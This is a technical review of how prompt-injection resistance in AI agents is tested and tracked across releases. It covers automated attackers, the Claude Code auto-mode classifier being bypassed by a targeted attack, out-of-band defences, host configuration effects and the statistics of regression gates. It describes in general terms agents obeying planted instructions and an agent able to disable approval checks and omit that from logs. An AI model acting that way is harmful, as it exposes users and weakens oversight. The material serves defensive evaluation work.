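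GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. This is only one product, but it shows that an automated tester can find failures that matter outside a benchmark.

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found a new class of direct injections whose success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. These injections succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also reports that the model kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

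The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. A different attacker could do better, so a developer that trains on its tester's findings also needs a tester whose attacks it has never used in training.

Kurakin and colleagues found that a sufficiently capable attacking program could still get models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public tests. Their scenarios are useful to testers because the attacker's goals are harmless. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text asks the agent to record some health readings. A model that usually obeys instructions in outside text may still refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but that can't explain why it refuses a harmless request. The resulting attack success rate measures how often the model obeys planted instructions, and shouldn't be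 read as the rate at which users would come to harm.

### The Claude Code Auto Mode case

In August 2026, a fixed test and a targeted attack gave very different results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block actions that the user would otherwise have to approve, and it became the default that month for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 runs against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and neither did any against Claude Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

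Anthropic had no access to the scenarios before the test, so it couldn't adjust the product to fit them. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models in the reported results, so the suite was fixed for those models.

The tests also revealed little about auto mode because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks turned off and no additional safeguards, the average attack success rate was only 0.09%. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so the 0.00% rate with auto mode mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks.

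OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on the same scenarios. The ASR was 19.03% when the model had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Still, 19.03% is far higher than the 0.05% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. One test used indirect injections and the other direct ones, so the figures don't conflict, but neither measures the model's resistance in general.

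Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published an attack aimed specifically at Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports a success rate of 60% to 80% in a small sample. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, while two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five.

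Chance can't explain the difference. Rehberger's three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 23% to 88%, while Trajectory Labs' zero in 720 is compatible with a rate of at most about 0.5% if the runs are independent. The two tests measured different things, since Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 prepared scenarios and Rehberger repeated one attack designed for this product.

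Both results can therefore be correct. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in six runs out of ten, the overall ASR would have been 0.8%, which most readers would still have considered excellent. The number of scenarios also limits what readers can infer from the test about new attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, up to about 5% of the others could still work, and attackers look for the ones that do.

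Rehberger's attack may not be a prompt injection. Willison (2026) first discussed it on a blog as an attack on prompt injection defences, but later accepted a reader's objection that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack worked through the agent's environment. If prompt injection is defined as requiring the model to obey planted text, the attack does not contradict the 0.00% figure.

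That distinction matters for interpreting the score, but not for the user, whose computer runs the attacker's code either way. A fixed suite built around one definition will leave out attacks that fall just outside it, but a tester asked to cause the harmful outcome by any means can find them.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. Rehberger's main conclusion is that auto mode can't replace running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

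### Defences enforced outside the model

Some defences use fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions the agent may take, so a model that obeys an injected instruction may still be unable to carry it out. Papers on several of these defences report almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this evidence comes from fixed benchmarks, which had also made earlier defences look strong.

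The paper's abstract overstates the point by claiming that every such defence has been validated only on fixed test cases. The paper later credits Progent's developers with running their own adaptive tests, in which attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Its more careful claim is that nobody has yet run a standard, independent adaptive test on all of these defences.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds on this kind of defence, also ran a small test of Progent. They used AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average ASR.

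| Environment | No defence, stock attack | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was low with Progent in place, but the adaptive attack may have been weak. Its wording was gentler than the stock attack's, and Narisetty and colleagues think this made the agent itself less likely to obey. Running the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent would have shown how much of the low ASR was due to the defence. The office results add no information about Progent, because the agent ignored the attacks there even without it.

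The protection also lowered average utility under the stock attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it made the agent use about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Although *AutoDojo*, published in the same month, was not written as a reply, its results support the view that Progent is harder to defeat by adapting the attack. But Nguyen and colleagues measured no benefit in INFUSE from two permission checks, one of which was an adapted version of Progent, and such checks did little about false values in the AgentPI tests. Adaptive tests of these defences should therefore include attacks that use only permitted actions, a test that Narisetty and colleagues name as the next experiment.

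### Dividing the work

Fixed cases work best for checking whether a new version has lost resistance the old one had. They are a poor guide to how the system would hold up against an attacker, as the gap between fixed and adapted split instructions showed. Adaptive testing is better at finding new failures, but changes in its score are harder to attribute to changes in the product.

Fixed tests and adaptive testing work best together when testers add the attacks that adaptive testing finds to the fixed suite. Each saved case needs the attack's full text, the state of the environment and the host's settings so that the team can repeat it. Testers should also run each attack several times on the version it succeeded against, since many of the competition's attacks did not work twice.

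Saved attacks alone can't show whether a repair is general, because developers may fix the attacks they have seen and leave similar ones working. Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed this in a two-week trial of auto mode's classifier, using synthetic attacks that were not limited to prompt injection. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and held back another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on the held-back set, and the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

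The stronger classifier also missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, a clear improvement overall. A team that reran only the attacks that had originally succeeded would have seen the gains and none of the new failures. The fixed suite therefore has to include attacks the system already resists as well as those that once succeeded.

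## Why test the host application together with the model?

A saved attack can be used to compare two model versions fairly only if the host application stays the same. The host controls what the model reads and what it can do, so a host update can make the same attack succeed or fail without any change in the model.

### What the host decides

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the host into eight parts, including tools, memory, permissions and checks on the agent's work. Six kinds of decision are directly relevant to prompt injection.

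| What the host decides | A change that could alter the risk |
|---|---|
| Which tools exist and how it describes them | A new connector lets the agent read messages from strangers |
| How files and pages become text | A new PDF reader extracts text that is invisible on the page |
| What it labels as untrusted | An update drops the markers around tool results |
| What it remembers | Notes taken from a web page now carry over to the next session |
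| Which actions need permission | The agent can now send email without asking |
| Which filters run | The filter covers web pages but not a newly added chat channel |

Some host settings can block an attack even if the model obeys the attacker. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a setting that selects a subset of tools, based on the user's request, before the agent acts. If the user asks only for a summary of the inbox and the host withholds the tool for sending email, a planted request to email the calendar to a stranger will fail.

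Testers can also isolate the effect of tagging untrusted content. In *PIBench*, Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) ran 16 models as agents that assess loan applications, both with and without tags around untrusted content and a short instruction to treat that content as data. With the tags and instruction, the average share of attacks that the agents resisted rose from 93.2% to 97.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 72.7% to 91.8%. GPT-5 Mini fell from 100% to 98.2%, but that is at most four runs and could be chance. The study comes from Taktile, the company whose tagging it tested.

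Attacks can succeed more often after a safeguard is added. Nguyen and colleagues added their version of Progent, which restricts the commands an agent may run, to the INFUSE host. The attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1% on the same 200 combinations of task and attack, while four other models showed no clear change. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the rise and did not record Sonnet's utility in this test. The restriction may have made the agent more likely to follow the attacker, or it may have changed how far the agent got before reaching its spending limit.

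The value of a safeguard also depends on the model. According to *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a strict restriction may add little security and greatly reduce utility for a model that already resists most attacks, but be essential for a weaker one. So a team that switches models can't assume its old safeguards still suit the product.

### The same model in different hosts

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven hosts on 328 cases in which malicious content stays in the host and affects a later, harmless request. The content might be in a memory, a skill or the summary of an earlier session. GPT-5.6-Sol had an ASR of 3.96% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, 16.93% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 5.20% in OpenClaw, though the OpenClaw figure is based on fewer cases.

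Zhang and colleagues chose the most permissive settings that each host supports, so these rates don't describe the products in ordinary use. They also ran each case only once, and the 328 cases are variants of 79 designs, so the cases provide less information than 328 independent ones would. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers train models with particular hosts, which is one possible reason for the gap. An OpenAI model, for example, may work better in OpenAI's own host.

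Claude Code had an ASR of 1.27% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest in the study, but 54.26% with MiniMax M2.5. The results therefore don't show that it is a less safe host in general. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a meaningful safety claim has to cover a particular pairing of host and model.

The success of these attacks depends on what the host keeps. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the attacks succeeded in 25.8% of 279 cases. When the experimenters cleaned the stored content before the later request, the rate fell to 1.8%. A host update that keeps notes longer, or stops clearing them, could therefore expose users to attacks that previously had no effect.

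In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) also found that changing only the host could determine whether a model caught an attack, and that which host did better varied between cases.

### Repeating successful attacks in other hosts

INFUSE tests more directly whether attacks carry over from one host to another. Its main results come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple host that gives the agent a single command line. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them with the same model and task in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which give the model structured tools. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) still worked.

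In the table, the original ASR covers all the runs with this group of attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent, including those that failed.

| New host | Model | Original ASR | Successful attacks repeated | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% |
| Claude Code | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% |
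| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of roughly 78%. But they tried each attack only once in the original host and report no rerun there. Some attacks that succeeded by luck would have failed on a second attempt in any host, just as many of the saved attacks from the Gray Swan competition failed when retried. The judge's inconsistency adds more noise.

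The original attack success rate (ASR) is a rough minimum for how often the successful attacks would have succeeded again in the original host. If every attack had the same chance of success, the earlier successes would succeed again at the original rate. If some attacks were reliably stronger, they would be overrepresented among the earlier successes, and the rerun rate would be higher.

For GPT-4o-mini, a rerun should therefore have given at least about 46.5%. The rates in the new hosts are far lower, so chance can't explain the whole drop. The same reasoning applies to Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, but its original ASR is harder to check because the 98 repeated successes exceed the 94 runs listed for the model in the main results. For the other three models, the share of attacks that still worked is close to or above the original ASR, so chance could explain the entire drop.

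Even a real fall in attack success would not prove that the new host protects the model, because an agent that struggles to use its tools will also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack in the full INFUSE suite, which has a different mix of tasks and attacks.

The experiment also left out attacks that had failed in the original host, some of which might work in Claude Code or Codex CLI, so the 22.4% is not an attack success rate for either product. A team that moves to a new host has to run the whole suite there, and should rerun the attacks that succeeded in the old host for comparison.

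The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to reuse old runs. Gray Swan took recorded agent runs and had the model under test continue each one from the point where the injection appeared. The report warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues a run recorded with a different model. A run recorded in an old host could cause similar problems, for example if it contains calls to tools that the new host lacks.

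### When an older model answers

The host can also decide which model answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block some requests in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biology. An older model may then answer instead, and for cybersecurity that model is Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes this fallback in its prompt injection tests because users will encounter it in the company's products.

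In one coding test, an attacking program from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The attack success rate per attempt was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

The previous model, Fable 5, had an ASR of 9.70% on the same test, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests. The test therefore mostly compared Opus 4.8 with itself, so the small difference between the two totals doesn't show that Fable 5.1 was hardly safer than Fable 5.

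The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 may not be due to the models alone. The classifier determined which model handled each request, so Fable 5.1 may have faced weaker attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that used the fallback and in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled directly.

Even so, the coding result shows how a change made for another purpose could affect prompt injection. If Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier stricter, Opus 4.8 would answer more requests, and the product's ASR could rise even though neither model had changed. A suite therefore needs to record which model answered each request.

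### Tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's products add two checks against prompt injection. A probe inspects tool results before the model acts on them and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also approves or blocks the agent's actions.

The table shows the results for Fable 5.1, with the fallback to older models switched on throughout. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

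| Test | Without these checks | With checks | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | Probe |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | Probe |
| Operating a graphical interface | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | Probe |
| Browsing | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | Probe and action classifier |

Runs without Anthropic's checks measure how often attacks succeed against the models alone. Developers who build their own hosts need that figure because their products may not include those checks. It can also reveal that a new model is easier to attack when a filter would otherwise hide the change. Runs with the checks better indicate the risk to users of the finished product.

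The two kinds of test can rank models differently. Against the stronger coding attacker, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without the probe, at 19.47% compared with 56.87% for Fable 5.1. With the probe, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 12.80% compared with 15.76% for Sonnet 5. A customer could reasonably choose either model, depending on whether their host includes the probe.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both checks to succeed. But a team can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because the same attack may be good at getting past both. A planted request that reads like ordinary business might escape the probe and lead to an action that looks legitimate. The browsing test used both checks together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Its attacks were also originally developed against Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. An attack aimed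 at Claude Code did get past auto mode.

The phrase "without safeguards" can mislead. The browsing test used Claude Cowork, which always runs the probe, so the version without it exists only for testing. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that other developers' models ran through public services that may have had some. Comparisons between companies may therefore reflect different sets of safeguards.

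### Connectors, updates and defaults

Changes to a host application can introduce a flaw that testing the model alone would miss. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability involving the coding tool Cursor and a connector to Supabase, a database service. The connector gave the agent access to database operations. The system treated text from users like trusted commands, so that text could trigger operations the agent was allowed to perform. Testing Cursor without the connector would not have exposed this flaw.

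An outside tool can also keep a user's approval after its owner changes it. In 2025, security researchers described this as a "rug pull" affecting the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The change doesn't require a new release of the host or the model, so a gate that runs only before releases won't catch it. The host would have to compare the tool's current description with the approved one and stop if they differ.

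A changed default caused errors in Anthropic's published results. The company's newest models began to think before answering whenever a developer left the thinking setting unspecified. Gray Swan had left it unspecified in some tests, so earlier system cards labelled runs as "without thinking" when the models had been thinking. With the settings corrected, the attack success rate against Opus 5 when it operated a graphical interface was 3.57% without thinking and 0.18% with it. Against the stronger coding attacker, the rate was higher with thinking (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). The same default could therefore make one part of a product safer and another less safe.

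Other changes to defaults, such as Claude Code's switch to auto mode, are meant to fix flaws. None of these accounts gives the same product's attack success rate immediately before and after the change. They show how a host application can alter the risk, but not how much each change mattered to users.

### The unit to test and record

A release gate should test the complete configuration that will ship: the model version, host version, settings, tools and safeguards together. The record of each test needs at least:

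- the exact version of every model that can answer, including fallbacks, and its reasoning setting
- the host version and system prompt
- the tools that were switched on, with the full text of their descriptions
- the rules for converting, labelling and remembering outside content
- the permission settings, the limits on files and network access, and the version and threshold of each filter.

Gertler and colleagues propose recording the configuration at release and at the start and end of each run, along with any important changes in between. The release record alone may be wrong, because users can override defaults and some agents can edit their own tools and settings. An agent that can turn off an approval requirement might also leave that change out of the record, so the host should write the log somewhere the agent can't alter. The proposal draws mainly on coding agents, and its usefulness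 for other products is untested.

No developer can test every combination of tools and settings that customers might choose. A published ASR should therefore come with a description of the combination tested, and customers who add a connector or turn off a check need to test their own version.

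## When is a change in the score a regression?

A second run of the same suite usually gives a slightly different attack success rate (ASR), even when the model, host and test cases have not changed. A score change is a regression when the new version does worse by more than chance explains, so a team has to know how much its scores vary by chance to recognise one.

### Why identical runs differ

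A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. One different token early in a run can lead an agent to open a different file and never read the planted text.

Results can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Nguyen and colleagues ran all of INFUSE at temperature zero and warn that fixed settings don't guarantee identical outputs from a commercial service. When they changed only the route requests took to the model, the ASR moved by 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Their judge adds more variation because it can give the same saved record two different scores.

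*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour and even make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance is above 50% and wrong if it is below. The variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. In an injection test, an attack that works in 40% of ordinary runs might never work at temperature zero, and the suite would miss it.

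### How precise is a single rate?

For *n* independent runs with a success rate of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. An ASR of 10% in 400 runs has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the interval is about 7% to 13%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

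Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent samples, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Miller separates the variance into differences between questions (here, scenarios) and randomness within each question, and repeats reduce only the randomness. In an example with evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and further repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, a team learns more from adding new scenarios than from running the same ones again.

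Different cases can also share parts. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and it tripled when he allowed for the shared passages. Injection suites often have this structure. InjecAgent, for instance, builds all its cases from the same few user requests and attacker instructions. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related cases as a cluster and calculate the error from the differences between clusters. If the only repetition is several runs per scenario, the tester can use each scenario's average as a single data point.

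The right interval also depends on what the team wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval is wider for the second because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

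A release gate often needs only the narrower claim, that the saved attacks work more often against the new version. If they do, users are more exposed to those attacks, even if other attacks work less often. A claim about resistance to attacks in general needs the wider interval, and even that may be too narrow because testers rarely choose attacks at random.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate mixed models, which estimate variation between and within questions together. These models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data.

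Official guidance only partly applies to injection tests of agents. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, covers both models and agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing and agent evaluations, and an injection test of an agent is both, though the document notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

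### What happens when the attacker can try again?

The attempt budget, *k*, is the number of tries an attacker gets at one scenario. If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Published results can be far from what this formula predicts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests with Agent Red Teaming, a collection of attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the ASR was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic has one chart for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which it used.

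The table compares these figures, and others from tests without additional safeguards, with the formula's predictions. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

| Test | ASR, one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
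| Opus 4.5, graphical interface, standard thinking | 0.71% | 200 | 76% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row because it applies one average rate to scenarios that differ in difficulty. In easy scenarios, an attack succeeds within the first few attempts and further attempts add nothing, while in hard ones every attempt may fail. The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario separately and then averages the results.

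A hypothetical mix of scenarios comes close to the Agent Red Teaming figures. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and have a 7.5% chance of working per attempt in the other 63%. The average ASR would be 4.7% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. This doesn't prove that any scenario is immune, because the three figures would be almost the same if attacks had a tiny chance of working in the 37%, and a thousand attempts might then break some of those scenarios.

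The formula could also understate the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts and later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The attackers in the 200-attempt tests were adaptive, but differences between scenarios evidently mattered more than this learning.

The safest approach is to test with the budget of interest. If that costs too much, a team can estimate how the success rate varies between scenarios and use that to calculate the result for a larger budget. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) does this by fitting a flexible curve to the number of successes in each task. On one set of 30 mathematics problems with five trials each, its 95% intervals for 60 trials contained the result based on 80 trials for all 20 models. But the intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, so a gate relying on them could detect only very large changes.

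Tironi and colleagues recommend direct calculation when there are at least as many trials as the budget of interest. They tested the method on reasoning problems. They also assumed that repeated trials are independent, which would not be true of trials by an adaptive attacker.

The number of attempts allowed also affects which regressions a test reveals. If an update raises a scenario's attack success rate per attempt from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts barely changes, because it was already above 99%. If an update raises the rate per attempt from 0.01% to 1%, a single-attempt test will probably miss it, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 1% to 63%. A team therefore has to give both versions the same number of attempts, and learns more by recording the result of every attempt than by recording only whether any succeeded.

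In the graphical-interface test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards lowered the single-attempt ASR from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the ASR with 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The last two figures match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, and a difference of one scenario is very weak evidence that the safeguards made anything worse.

### What can zero successes show?

With no successes, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies perfect certainty. A better method is to find the highest true rate that would not make this result very unlikely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is approximately 3/*n*, the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%.

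For the 720 failed attacks in Anthropic's Auto Mode test, the bound is about 0.4% if the runs are independent. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent results, one per scenario, and the bound would be about 4%. The limits of 0.5% and 5% mentioned earlier are slightly higher because they come from two-sided intervals.

The 0.4% bound applies to reruns of the same 72 attacks on the same system. The 4% bound also allows for similar scenarios not in the test.

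If repeats agree only partly, the bound falls between these. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how strongly the results within a scenario agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 runs count as about 131 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%. The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so it needs an estimate from other tests or should use the cautious bound.

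The Decoder's later article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed under the same test conditions. Repeating the same 129 scenarios would not lower this bound.

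### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When both versions are tested on the same cases, analyzing the difference within each case gives a more precise comparison than calculating a separate interval for each version. A case that is easy to attack on the old version is usually easy on the new one too, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. In an example by Miller, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and this pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

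McNemar's test is the usual paired method when each case is run once per version and the outcome is success or failure. It ignores cases where both versions gave the same result and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would explain.

Nguyen and colleagues used it when they replayed successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini in two other hosts. On the 90 cases that the hosts shared, the attacks worked 22.2% of the time in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI. The published rates and test statistic imply these counts, assuming the usual correction for small samples:

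| | Worked in Codex CLI | Failed in Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked in Claude Code** | 7 | 13 |
| **Failed in Claude Code** | 9 | 61 |

The test uses only the 13 and the 9. If neither host were worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (*p* = 0.52), so the result is not evidence of a difference.

The result is also not evidence that the hosts are equally safe. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower in Claude Code to 15 points higher. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 90 cases reuse a smaller number of tasks and attacks.

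The same test gave a clear result for the smaller Meta-SecAlign model, whose ASR on up to 400 shared cases was less than half that of the original Llama model (*p* < 0.001). The published statistic implies that about 87 attacks worked only on the original model and about 30 only on Meta-SecAlign. With one run per case, some of those 30 may have succeeded by chance, but others could be new weaknesses. A team should therefore read the newly successful attacks even when the overall ASR has fallen.

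McNemar's test in this form doesn't suit several runs per scenario. The tester can instead calculate the difference in each scenario's ASR between the two versions, then find the average difference and its standard error. Related scenarios still need to be grouped into clusters.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

If a gate blocks a release only when it finds a statistically significant rise, a team that tests less will pass more easily, because almost no rise is significant with few enough runs.

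A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the new version is not much worse. Before testing, the team chooses a margin, the largest rise in ASR it will accept. The new version passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is below the margin. With too few runs, the interval is too wide for the version to pass.

Suppose Claude Code were the new version in the 90-case comparison and the margin were 5 percentage points. The version would fail because the interval extends to about 15 points, but this wouldn't prove a regression. The team would have to run more cases or find a reason to accept the uncertainty.

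The margin depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and what the new version offers in return, so statistics can't determine it. Even a margin of 2 percentage points lets an ASR of 2% double. If each of ten releases is 1 point worse than the last, all of them may pass a 2-point margin while the ASR rises by 10 points in total. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one would catch this.

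### How many runs does a comparison need?

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size. For two independent sets of runs, a standard approximation for the number needed per version is

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. A one-sided test detects only a rise, which is usually sufficient for a gate.

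| Change in ASR | Independent runs per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | About 110 |
| 2% to 4% | About 900 |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,000 |
| 20% to 22% | About 5,100 |

Halving the size of the rise more than triples the number of runs needed to detect it. A 2-point rise is also harder to detect when the attack success rate (ASR) is already high, because results near 20% vary more than results near 2%. A two-sided test, which also looks for improvements, would need about 1,140 runs per version to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

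With only 100 runs per version, the same approximation gives roughly a 20% chance of detecting that doubling, so the team would probably see no significant change and might conclude that nothing had happened.

Non-inferiority tests also need many runs. If both versions have a true ASR of 2%, showing with 80% power that the new one is less than 2 points worse takes about 600 runs per version. A 1-point margin takes about 2,400.

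Pairing can lower these numbers, while clustering can raise them. Miller's formula for paired comparisons includes the number of questions and the number of answers to each. In one example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Even unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, based on detecting a 3-point difference.

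Many injection suites are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, reports results on 35 cases with an injection and 10 without. If the old version resists all 35 and each case is run once, the new version has to fail at least five, an ASR of 14%, for the rise to be significant in a one-sided paired test. A suite this small can still reveal a serious weakness, and developers can read every record, but it can't show that a small change in the rate is real.

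### Checking many channels at once

A gate that checks each channel separately has more chances to raise a false alarm. With twelve independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a release that is no worse than the last has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of triggering at least one alarm.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks. Each of the twelve checks then uses a threshold of about 0.4%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The stricter threshold makes missed regressions more likely. With 900 runs per version in one channel, the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% falls from 80% to about 44%. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 1,760 runs per version in every channel.

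The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of AI evaluation, applies it to its main comparisons and treats the rest as exploratory. A release team can make a similar distinction, but has to do so before seeing the results. Otherwise it could dismiss an unwelcome alarm by reclassifying that channel as exploratory.

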